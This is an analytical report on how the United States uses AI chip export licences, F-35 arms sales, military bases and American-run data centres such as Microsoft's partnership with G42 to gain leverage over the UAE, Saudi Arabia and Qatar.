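# US leverage over Gulf AI partners: chip licences, American-run data centers, arms and security guarantees

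## Who holds what: chips, permissions, protection and money

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are Gulf monarchies that grew rich on oil and gas and now want to train and run artificial intelligence on a large scale. They need chips from American designers, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, and they also look to the United States for weapons and for help in a war. The US government can grant a chip licence or an arms sale, delay it for months, or withdraw it. It has used this power to ask Gulf governments to change their conduct, above all their dealings with China.

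Leverage is the ability to change a partner's conduct by threatening to withhold something, when the loss would hurt the partner more than it would hurt you. A cutoff would also hurt the United States, because American companies earn money from Gulf chip sales, run data centers in the Gulf and take Gulf investment. Two sides are in mutual dependence when cutting ties would hurt both so much that neither can threaten it without risking serious harm to itself.

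### The parties and what they want

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the country's AI plans, so an American official who bargains with G42 is in practice bargaining with the part of the Emirati state that handles security. Core42 is G42's cloud and data-center unit. G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala also back MGX, a fund that invests in AI companies and infrastructure. According to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), MGX was exploring plans to raise up to $50 billion from outside investors.

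The Saudi counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025. Qatar has taken part mainly by investing through its sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority.

On the American side, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export rules and decides on licences to export chips. The other American parties are the chip designers and the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers. The main hyperscalers, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, buy the chips and would like to put many of them where power is cheap.

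Frontier AI requires training data, algorithms, advanced chips and data centers with a great deal of electricity. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, published in mid-2025 by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, credits the United States with a monopoly in only one of these, chip design. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, but US export law still applies to them because the designs and much of the production technology are American. The Gulf states have capital, energy and accommodating regulators, while slow permits and a crowded grid delay new data centers in the United States.

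Gulf governments want a source of income after oil, and the UAE also hopes to sell AI services to countries that can't build their own. The US has more mixed aims, which CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, sorts into three kinds: having Gulf infrastructure run on American rather than Chinese technology, selling chips and cloud services while attracting Gulf capital, and shaping international AI rules through safeguards built into the infrastructure. These aims conflict, because a government that badly wants to make a sale is in a weak position to threaten to stop it.

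Some analysts wanted Washington to ask for much more than it had. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written after President Trump's Gulf tour of May 2025, proposes making chip access conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. It also suggests that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones and match American AI investment in the Gulf with investment in the United States. It does not propose a complete break with Chinese AI, which it describes as unrealistic.

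Arms sales and security guarantees are handled by different offices from chip exports. The State Department approves arms sales, and Congress gets notice of the large ones. A president can promise to defend a country by executive order, which binds less than a treaty because the next president can revoke it. Still, decisions about chips and protection are not entirely separate. When BIS loosened its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it cited Emirati help in the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran that February.

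### How a chip licence works

The controlled goods are called "advanced computing items". BIS lists powerful AI chips under classification number 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, with ".a" for the strongest and ".b" for a weaker tier. Related ".z" entries cover other products that contain such chips.

Exporters formally need a licence to send the ".a" items anywhere in the world. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS enforces this requirement only for destinations in certain country groups, and for companies, wherever they operate, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS narrowed enforcement through guidance in May 2025 and May 2026, and could presumably widen it again the same way, without writing a new rule.

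US export rules sort countries into groups that determine which licence exceptions each country may use. An exception lets an exporter who meets its terms ship without applying for a licence. Groups A:1 to A:4 broadly follow membership of international control regimes such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Group A:5 gets the best treatment on exceptions, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. Countries in Group B can use fewer exceptions. The D groups mark concerns, including chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and missile technology (D:4), and a D listing removes some of the access that a B listing gives. The UAE had both a B and a D listing until July 2026.

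Gulf chip orders became subject to US licensing through Country Group D:4, a list in the US export rules that long included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Officials drew up the list over missiles, so it is an odd fit for determining who needs a licence for AI servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the chip requirement for countries in the group.

The Gulf buyer doesn't apply for the licence. Normally the exporter does, for example a chip company, a server maker or a hyperscaler equipping its own site, and it answers for the proper use of the licence afterwards. The procedure is in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the relevant part of the export regulations:

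1. BIS registers the application. Within nine days it approves it, announces that it intends to deny it, returns it, asks for more information or refers it to other departments.
2. The departments that review it, usually Defense, Energy and State, have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that gives no reasoned answer in that time counts as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee. A department that loses there can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president.
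4. The government must decide the case, or put it before the president, within 90 calendar days.

The 90-day clock can stop while the applicant answers questions or considers proposed conditions, while US officials check the buyer's identity and reliability, and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how it will use the goods. An administration can therefore lawfully delay a licence without refusing it. Even a refusal leaves room to bargain, because BIS must first send a letter of intent to deny, which sets out any changes that would make the bureau reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

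An approved licence generally runs for four years and covers named parties, a stated use, and a fixed quantity and dollar value. BIS can attach conditions, such as reporting duties or limits on moving the goods between approved users, and the exporter must send these in writing to the parties they apply to. War on the Rocks reports that the conditions for one Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricted access by staff from embargoed countries or from organisations on US restricted lists.

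Those conditions also stop binding the buyer if the goods later become exportable without a licence or under an exception. The goods themselves remain under US export law, and any exception has its own terms. So when BIS eases its licensing rules for a country, it may release buyers there from promises it had negotiated.

Taking a licence away is quicker than granting one. BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice, and it can order a shipment already at sea to turn back or unload at any port of call. It does not need to show that anyone broke the rules. In a 2011 notice, *Export Administration Regulations*, BIS said it may also revoke a licence if the United States later acquires an interest in stopping the export, "including a foreign policy interest". It can also revise, suspend or revoke licence exceptions, under *Protective administrative measures*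 in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Revocation stops chips that have not yet arrived, but it cannot bring back or switch off chips already running in a Gulf data center, although US law still restricts their resale and transfer.

BIS can change its rules almost as fast as it can revoke a licence. Most federal agencies have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then wait before the final version takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export controls from these requirements. The July 2026 rule for the UAE took effect on the day it first appeared for public inspection, four days before the Federal Register published it.

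Gulf governments had already seen how quickly the rules could change. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and put the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the middle one, with limits on the chips they could import. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, days before it was due to start. That reversal favoured the Gulf, but a buyer planning a data center to last ten years has to allow for an unfavourable one.

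### Where leverage comes from

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade gives one country power over another. One of its leading cases is Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the east and southeast. Hirschman, an economist, called the power that comes from being able to interrupt trade the "influence effect". It grows with how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard the partner would find it to replace. Hirschman thought this potential for power existed in ordinary trade between any large country and a small one, even if nobody planned it. The book got little attention when it was published, as the economist Barry Eichengreen recalled in March 2026, but it has come back into fashion as states again use trade as an instrument of power.

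Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argue in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that both sides usually lose when ties break, but the less dependent side loses less and so has more leverage. They distinguish sensitivity, the harm a change does before anyone has had time to adapt, from vulnerability, the harm that remains afterwards. An Emirati data center is sensitive if one missed shipment of chips disrupts it, and vulnerable if nobody else can fill its racks the following year. Leverage therefore depends heavily on the partner's outside option, meaning what it could get elsewhere if the supplier refused.

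Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Global finance and communications tend to grow around a few hubs because each new user gains by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the idea as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

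A state that is home to the hub also needs laws and agencies that let it act. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor international bank messaging and cut countries out of it. On the internet, the United States could compel companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting off other countries.

Washington has the institution it needs for AI chips in BIS. It is less clear whether chips form a network in this sense. Farrell and Newman set aside goods that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and a chip sale looks a lot like the older case of one buyer without a substitute supplier. Chips are a chokepoint because buyers all over the world have to go through the same handful of American designers. American-run data centers come closer to the panopticon, since whoever administers the servers can log who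 uses them.

A threat to cut off chips weakens as the supplier's own loss from a cutoff grows. In an example with invented numbers, a buyer gets 100 units of value a year from a supplier's chips and could get 40 from the best substitute, so it would lose 60 in a cutoff. The supplier demands a political concession that would leave the buyer 20 worse off. If the buyer refuses, the supplier will carry out the threat only if it values following through more than it would lose from the cutoff. The buyer doesn't know how much the supplier values following through, and thinks any value from 0 to 60 is equally likely. If the supplier would lose *C* from the cutoff, the chance that it follows through is (60 − *C*)/60. Multiplying that by the buyer's loss of 60 gives an expected loss from refusing of 60 − *C*.

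| Supplier's own cost of cutting ties | Chance it follows through | Buyer's expected loss from refusing | Buyer's response to a demand costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 50 | Concedes |
| 30 | 50% | 30 | Concedes |
| 50 | 17% | 10 | Refuses |

The buyer needs the chips as much in the last row as in the first, but the supplier would lose more from a cutoff, say because its own companies have built data centers in the buyer's country. The demand fails once the supplier's loss would exceed 40, even though at 50 it would still lose less than the buyer. A better substitute also weakens the supplier's demand. If the substitute is worth 70 instead of 40, the buyer would lose only 30 from a cutoff. When the supplier would also lose 30, the buyer's expected loss falls to 15, which is too little to win the concession.

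The arithmetic leaves out partial measures, which matter a lot in practice. Delaying a licence for six months hurts the supplier far less than ending the relationship, so the buyer has more reason to believe a threat to delay.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to argue that unequal dependence does not by itself produce political influence. A supplier that has already used its strong position to get better commercial terms can get a political concession only by giving up some of those terms. The two sides will make that trade if it leaves both better off than a purely commercial bargain would, and this has nothing to do with which side depends more on the other. Wagner adds that bargaining strength also depends on patience, and the side that needs the deal less may be the less patient one.

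His point about paying for influence still applies, although his model assumes two parties who know everything about each other, and Washington and Abu Dhabi are far from that. CSET makes a similar point about an August 2025 arrangement under which Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. CSET thinks that selling permission risks weakening the leverage it provides.

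Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, criticised his own 1945 book for neglecting the forces that work against dependence. The dependent country watches the relationship closely, while the dominant one has many others to attend to, so the dependent country tends to work harder to escape than the dominant one does to keep it in. The Gulf states have the money to try to reduce their dependence on the United States.

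### Four questions for each case

The theory yields four questions to put to every episode in which Washington used, or might have used, its position.

1. What could Washington withhold? Chips on order count and chips already installed mostly don't. A delay is also a different threat from a cutoff, and a more believable one.

2. What would withholding have cost Washington? The bill can include lost chip sales, idle American data centers, Gulf investment that goes elsewhere, and access to military bases. Much of it would fall on a few large companies, which can lobby against the measure, so the political cost may be higher than the economic one.

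3. What outside option did the partner have? For the best chips in 2025 it was poor. Lawfare judged that only the United States could supply them at scale, because controls on chipmaking tools limited both the quality and the volume of Chinese production. The gap was not fixed, though: CSET cites an estimate from early 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a trained model. In cloud services the Gulf already had alternatives. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform for government services ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei had a cloud region in Riyadh. War on the Rocks argues that extra US scrutiny of cloud customers under Biden tilted some Gulf buyers towards Huawei, but it concedes that nobody documented a wave of switching, and it gives no figures.

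4. What did Washington obtain? A concession the partner would have made anyway is no evidence of leverage, and one that Washington bought with some other favour is weaker evidence than one it got by threat. Some concessions also shrink on inspection. G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, ahead of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft, but Lawfare points out that control of the assets passed to a new investment vehicle under the same national security adviser. If Washington wanted G42 out of Chinese technology companies, it succeeded. If it wanted Abu Dhabi's money out of them, it did not.

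## Fighter jets and bases: the F-35 talks with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States was pressing the UAE over Chinese technology before AI chips became the main export it could withhold. In 2021 its leverage was the sale of Lockheed Martin's F-35, a stealth fighter that only Israel flies in the Middle East. The UAE withdrew from the purchase. In 2025 President Trump promised the same aircraft to Saudi Arabia, whose ties with China raised similar concerns.

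### The Emirati purchase

In September 2020 the UAE normalised relations with Israel in the Abraham Accords, and the first Trump administration then offered it F-35s. The accords probably made the offer easier, according to *Would the F-35 Address Saudi Arabia’s Air Defense Gaps?*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. The official notice, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *UAE to Buy 50 F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*, covered up to 50 jets and 54 engines for about $10.4 billion. Eighteen drones and some $10 billion of munitions brought the package to $23 billion, according to the UAE Embassy's *United Arab Emirates Embassy in Washington, DC Statement on Letters of Agreement* (2021). The Senate rejected an attempt to block the sale. The two governments finalised the letters of agreement, which serve as the contract in a government-to-government sale, on 19 January 2021, the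 day before Joe Biden took office.

According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*, the Biden administration reviewed the sale and confirmed in April 2021 that it would go ahead. By then, American officials wanted the UAE to change its dealings with China.

US officials' main demand concerned Huawei, the Chinese company that supplied equipment for the UAE's 5G network. They feared that Chinese intelligence could use masts near an air base to collect data on the jets. According to press reports from June 2021, they asked the UAE to remove Huawei's equipment within about four years, before the first jets were due in 2026 or 2027. Emirati officials replied that they would need more time and an affordable replacement.

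The other dispute was about Khalifa Port, near Abu Dhabi, where the Chinese shipping company COSCO has a container terminal. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2021 that China was secretly building a military facility there. The UAE stopped the work after American officials objected. Anwar Gargash, a senior Emirati adviser, publicly acknowledged stopping the work that December but denied that the facility was military.

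On 14 December 2021 the UAE suspended the F-35 talks. *UAE suspends multi-billion dollar weapons deal in sign of growing frustration* (Salem, Hansler and Alkhaldi, CNN) quotes an Emirati official who gave the reasons as "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis". On sovereignty, Emirati officials objected to American limits on how and where they could use the jets after buying them, according to TRT World (2021). The Emirati embassy called the United States its preferred supplier and said that talks might resume.

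Eleven days earlier, the UAE had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale isn't a stealth aircraft, so it was only a partial substitute for the F-35. The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) interpreted the order as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. If so, the attempt failed too, because Washington kept the conditions and the UAE went without the F-35.

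The UAE changed little on the points in dispute. C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance* reported that it was still working with Huawei a month after the suspension. Leaked US intelligence documents published in 2023 indicated that work at the port had resumed. In September 2024 a senior Emirati official said the UAE did not expect to reopen the F-35 talks, whoever won the American election.

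That same month Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a title that only India had held until then. The title signals closer military planning, exercises and industrial cooperation, but it doesn't commit the US to defend the UAE or give the UAE a right to buy a particular weapon. Even so, Washington had raised the UAE's standing without getting the network change it had asked for.

### The Saudi package of November 2025

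On 17 November 2025, the day before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman came to the White House, Trump said he would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia. The kingdom had asked for 48, and Reuters (2025) had reported two weeks earlier that the request still needed cabinet-level approval and notice to Congress.

Trump also promised the jets without requiring Saudi Arabia to normalise relations with Israel. Biden's officials had discussed the sale as part of a larger bargain that included normalisation. Israel asked Trump to keep that link, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025).

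The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the official summary of the visit, lists commitments of very different weight together. Its only reference to the F-35 is the phrase "future F-35 deliveries", with no number, date or price.

| Item | What the two sides did in November 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| F-35s | Trump approved a package with "future" deliveries | State Department approved a possible sale of 48 in September |
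| Strategic Defense Agreement | Both leaders signed it | In the White House summary, no promise to defend the kingdom |
| Major non-NATO ally status | Trump announced it at a dinner | State Department used the title by July |
| AI memorandum | Both governments signed it | Chip exports still depend on US export rules |
| Civil nuclear cooperation | Joint declaration that negotiations were complete | Senators are trying to block the resulting agreement |
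| Saudi investment in the US | Pledge raised from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion | No timetable in the pledge |

The defence agreement makes it easier for American defence companies to operate in Saudi Arabia, commits the kingdom to help pay US costs, and records that Riyadh regards the United States as its primary strategic partner. The Council on Foreign Relations says it also expands American military access. Washington wanted most of these terms.

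Major non-NATO ally status, a category in US law, lets a country borrow equipment for joint research, receive surplus American arms ahead of others and host American reserve stocks. Despite the name, it creates no duty to defend anyone, and a president can end it after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar already had it. The White House summary does not mention the status, and Bloomberg's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025) quoted Trump as saying he intended to designate the kingdom formally. The State Department described Saudi Arabia as already a major non-NATO ally when it approved almost $2 billion of air-defence weapons the following July, according to L'Orient Today's *US approves nearly $2 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia*.

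The AI memorandum offers the kingdom access to leading American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". That is the only explicit safeguard of this kind in the summary, which mentions no condition about China for the jets. The summary also doesn't make chips depend on arms purchases or the reverse. The Commerce Department authorised chips for Humain that week in a separate decision.

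Saudi Arabia's side of the bargain is also vague. The Middle East Institute thinks the investment pledge could take decades to fulfil, because the kingdom's annual output is about $1.25 trillion and its Public Investment Fund manages about $1 trillion.

### Where the Saudi sale stands

Presidential approval is only the second of seven stages in a foreign military sale, as American Machinist's *Trump's F-35 Nod is Far From a Deal* (2025) pointed out. In March 2026, Trump again described the sale to Saudi Arabia as approved, though the formal reviews were still to come, as The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026) noted.

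On 17 September 2026, the State Department approved the possible sale of 48 F-35s and 49 engines to Saudi Arabia, with software, spare parts and support, for an estimated $24.3 billion. Congress doesn't have to approve an arms sale, although Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) says this one still needs congressional approval. Congress has 30 days from formal notice to pass a resolution blocking the sale, which the president can veto. AGSI dates that notice to the day of the approval, but Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026) treated it as still to come. If AGSI's date is right, the 30 days ended in mid-October. The House was in recess until November, so a blocking resolution had little chance of passing in time.

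Once that period ends, the two governments can sign a contract but don't have to. AGSI expected long training and integration to follow any signature.

When the US approved the sale, ten months after promising the jets, American officials were still asking what Saudi Arabia would agree to do about Chinese access. i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment had questioned whether the sites for the jets could be made secure, because Chinese military personnel have access to Saudi bases and the kingdom uses Chinese telecoms equipment. China has also sold Saudi Arabia ballistic missiles. The Jerusalem Post's *Any Saudi F-35 sale must safeguard Israel’s military edge, expert tells 'Post'* reported that intelligence analysts were examining whether Riyadh would restrict contact with Chinese personnel and remove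 some of the Chinese equipment from sensitive sites.

Since 2008, US law has also required the government to consider whether a major arms sale in the region would erode Israel's ability to counter credible military threats. The State Department says the Saudi sale "will not alter the military balance in the region", although 48 jets would nearly equal Israel's current 50.

Congress could also challenge other parts of the November package. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, said on 1 December 2026 that they expected a vote within days on their resolution to block the nuclear agreement (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

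### How an arms sale creates dependence

The United States can influence a buyer before a contract is signed. The State Department first consults the relevant committees of Congress informally, and they can delay a sale for months by asking questions. Congress then receives formal notice under section 36(b) of the Arms Export Control Act, which the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notifications* (2024) summarises. Congress has never stopped a sale with a resolution of disapproval, since it would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto. However, AGSI explains that Congress can pass an ordinary law to restrict or condition a sale at any point up to delivery.

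A buyer still faces risk after signing a letter of agreement, because the standard terms let the US government suspend or cancel it in unusual circumstances when the national interest requires. The UAE had signed letters with prices and delivery dates but received no F-35s.

A buyer depends more on the United States after delivery, because a modern fighter needs constant maintenance. Saudi Arabia has flown American F-15s for decades and still buys their upkeep from the United States. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon office that manages these sales, publishes notices of them. DSCA's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) covers $3 billion of F-15 spare parts, repairs and software support. DSCA's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2025) covers a $500 million arrangement for ordering supplies through the American system, and a second notice with the same title and date covers $500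 million of training for Saudi army helicopter crews and mechanics.

The F-35 ties its owner even more closely to the United States, which supplies its software updates and, for most foreign buyers, the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. American Machinist put the average price of an F-35A at $82.4 million, or about $4 billion for 48. The official Saudi estimate is six times that. The figures aren't directly comparable, because such estimates are usually ceilings and include far more than aircraft, but the gap suggests that much of the purchase is equipment and services beyond the jets.

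Washington also keeps some control over the weapons after a sale. The buyer promises to use them for agreed purposes, guard them to American standards and ask permission before passing them on. Under end-use monitoring, US officials check that the buyer keeps these promises, and for sensitive items they may inspect storage sites and check serial numbers. These inspections can reveal that a missile is missing, but they give the US no authority over the country's phone network, so Washington had to negotiate about Huawei separately.

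Leverage from arms sales works slowly. The UAE would have waited at least five years between signing and receiving its first jet. Halting spare parts would ground a fleet gradually, and would weaken an air force that Washington wants on its side against Iran. Smaller measures are easier to sustain. Biden, for example, suspended sales of offensive munitions to Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2024 over the war in Yemen. But delays can also damage relations. *Three Broken Teacups*, an article from the US Air Force's university, lists slow deliveries of missile defences among the reasons US ties with the UAE soured.

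### The bases, and what the hosts can withhold

The United States also needs the Gulf states, most concretely for bases for its forces. Published estimates from 2024 and 2025, before the Iran war, give a rough idea of troop numbers in a normal year. Those numbers can rise by thousands in a crisis.

| Host | Main sites | US troops, approximate | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Camp Arifjan, Ali Al Salem Air Base | 13,500 | Army headquarters, supplies and transport |
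| Qatar | Al Udeid Air Base | 10,000 | Regional command and air operations |
| Bahrain | Naval Support Activity Bahrain | 9,000 | Headquarters of the Fifth Fleet |
| UAE | Al Dhafra Air Base | 3,500 | Surveillance, refuelling and fighter aircraft |
| Saudi Arabia | Prince Sultan Air Base | 2,500 | Fighter aircraft and air defence |

These forces deter attacks on the host, and their departure would hurt it. But the host owns the land and can limit what the Americans do from it. In February 2024 the UAE told Washington that it would no longer allow strikes on Yemen and Iraq from Al Dhafra without advance notice, and the Pentagon moved some aircraft to Qatar.

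The move shows that influence runs both ways. The UAE restricted American operations with little apparent harm to itself, and still became a Major Defense Partner that September. Washington could use Al Udeid instead, so no single host could stop it, but it would be far worse off if several refused at once. Hosts have a strong reason to refuse, because a base can attract attacks, as Iran's missile attack on Al Udeid in June 2025 showed.

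Bases also complicate the argument about protecting the F-35. TWZ's *UAE F-35 Stealth Fighter Deal Hangs by a Thread* includes a photograph showing that the US Air Force had stationed its own F-35s at Al Dhafra before it offered any to the UAE. American crews guard and maintain those aircraft and can fly them home. A sale would have put F-35s under Emirati control for decades, beside the same phone network. The worry about Huawei was therefore reasonable, but the UAE could fairly ask why the risk had been acceptable until then.

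### Did the jets change technology choices?

Washington failed to get the UAE to give up its Huawei network, even though it withheld an aircraft that no other country could match. The pause in work at Khalifa Port is better evidence of US influence, but it is hard to credit to the F-35. A suspected Chinese base would have endangered the whole military relationship, and the work apparently resumed after the sale collapsed.

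The sovereignty objection helps explain the failure, whether or not it was also a bargaining position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the F-35 was worth 60 units more to the UAE than the Rafale, and that replacing Huawei would have cost 40. The UAE should then have agreed. But if limits on how and where it could fly the jets reduced their value by 25, the F-35's advantage fell to 35, and the UAE was better off refusing. Each condition Washington added weakened its threat to withhold the jets, because the UAE had less to lose.

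Turkey's experience suggests that a more credible threat would not have been enough to make the UAE drop Huawei. Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian S-400 air defences, a case that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia* discusses alongside the Emirati one. The UAE therefore knew that Washington could really refuse the aircraft, but it still chose to keep Huawei.

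The Saudi case hasn't yet fully tested the claim. Trump promised the F-35s early, and the official summary includes no condition about China. But the aircraft haven't been delivered, so Washington still has years in which it could set terms. It might also succeed by asking for less. Removing Chinese equipment from a few air bases costs much less than replacing a national phone network and would address most of the danger to the jets, though it would do little to change which companies build Saudi Arabia's data centers.

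Meanwhile, war has made it harder for Washington to refuse Saudi Arabia. By September 2026 the conflict was drawing the kingdom in deeper, and an administration rushing air-defence weapons to Riyadh had less reason to start a dispute over telecoms contracts. Saudi Arabia is also the largest customer for American arms, and it has European Typhoons and Tornados as well as F-15s.

The UAE made its larger break with Chinese technology later, for American AI rather than fighter jets, when G42 sold its Chinese holdings ahead of Microsoft's investment. The lost F-35 sale may have contributed by showing the UAE that the US would refuse a deal, though nobody has documented that link. A simpler explanation is that the UAE could defend itself with French jets but had no comparable substitute for American AI chips.

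## American companies running Gulf data centers: Microsoft, G42 and Stargate UAE

G42's break with Chinese suppliers came with a contract it signed with Microsoft in April 2024. The US government didn't sign the contract and had no agreement with the UAE on transfers of AI technology at the time, but it had authority over Microsoft. An American company must obey US export law in Abu Dhabi as well as at home, it is accountable for the export licences it holds, and American courts have jurisdiction over its property. If such a company runs a Gulf data center, US officials can tell it whom to keep out, without having to get the same promise from a foreign government and then verify it.

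But the operator has its own interests, since it earns money from the customers it screens and wants more chips for the same site.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft (2024) announced on 15 April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, took a seat on G42's board. The seat lets Microsoft see G42's plans and object to them, but doesn't let it outvote Abu Dhabi.

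G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the UAE's largest, was planning the same move, with software from Core42 to keep its data under Emirati rules. The Abu Dhabi government later signed a multi-year agreement with Microsoft and Core42 for a cloud system to handle 11 million government interactions a day, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi signs sovereign cloud deal with Microsoft and G42*. Banks and ministries can take years to move their systems to another cloud, so these contracts made it harder for the UAE to break with Microsoft and probably added more to American leverage than the board seat did.

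Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention Huawei, but G42 said it would remove Huawei's hardware from its systems, according to Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that the investment "required negotiation" with the Biden administration. It also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department the year before about scaling back in China. If Bloomberg was right, officials had won part of the concession before Microsoft invested, and the investment was partly G42's reward. Removing the hardware was also a fairly small job, because G42 had to replace equipment in its own systems, while the F-35 talks had run into trouble over an entire national 5G network.

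Microsoft and G42 tied the investment to a contract they call the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the two companies are the only parties. They consulted the US and UAE governments while drafting it, and each company gives security assurances to its own government. Microsoft says it also revised the draft in response to comments from Republicans and Democrats in Congress. The agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible use of AI and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computers.

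Under the terms reported in a Reuters story, *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024), G42 may not let Chinese firms use Microsoft's technology to train AI models. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It could then seize G42's assets in many countries without relying on Emirati courts. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft may also audit how G42 uses the technology. Microsoft's own documents refer to a compliance system based on auditing standards, but don't specify what Microsoft may inspect or how often.

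The US government had only indirect control over these safeguards. The companies had not published them when Reuters reported on them in May 2024, and Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress still had not received a comprehensive briefing. It is up to Microsoft to impose the penalties on G42, a company it partly owns. The government had more leverage through export licences, which Microsoft needed to bring advanced chips into the UAE.

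### The licences Microsoft obtained

In September 2024, the Commerce Department approved one of those licences for a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE. The approval came five months after the investment, a delay that Axios attributes to continuing fears that the technology would end up in China. Microsoft had to deny access to staff from embargoed countries and restricted organisations, people physically in China, the Chinese government, employees of any organisation headquartered in China, and individuals under Treasury sanctions.

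The licence also barred Microsoft from letting anyone from the embargoed countries use the site to train models. Customers can train models remotely, so physical security can't enforce that condition. Microsoft has to know who its customers are and what they are running.

Microsoft counts its chips as equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia model, so that it can add different types together. Under licences from the Biden years, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400 in Nvidia's newer GB300s. The actual number of GB300s is much smaller, since each does the work of many A100s. With all of them installed, Microsoft would have the equivalent of 81,900 A100s in the country, nearly four times its earlier total. Microsoft says the new licences are based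 on "updated and stringent technology safeguards" but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell whether the terms are tighter than those of 2024.

The new chips had not shipped when Microsoft disclosed the licences that November. Smith expected them to ship within months for use in Microsoft's own UAE data centers, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*.

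Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that G42 was still waiting for its own licences at that point. Both companies wanted Nvidia chips for the UAE and Microsoft got them first, so Washington evidently gave some weight to American operation. But the long wait for new approvals had hurt Microsoft too. Smith told Semafor that the company had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE.

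Future approvals matter a lot to Microsoft, which plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. About $7.3 billion of that fell before the end of 2025, including the G42 stake and more than $4.6 billion for data centers. Most of the remaining $7.9 billion is for more AI and cloud infrastructure.

Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion* reports that G42's subsidiary Khazna, an Emirati developer, will deliver an extra 200 megawatts of data center capacity. It should start to come online before the end of 2026. Megawatts measure electrical power, and the industry uses them as shorthand for a data center's size.

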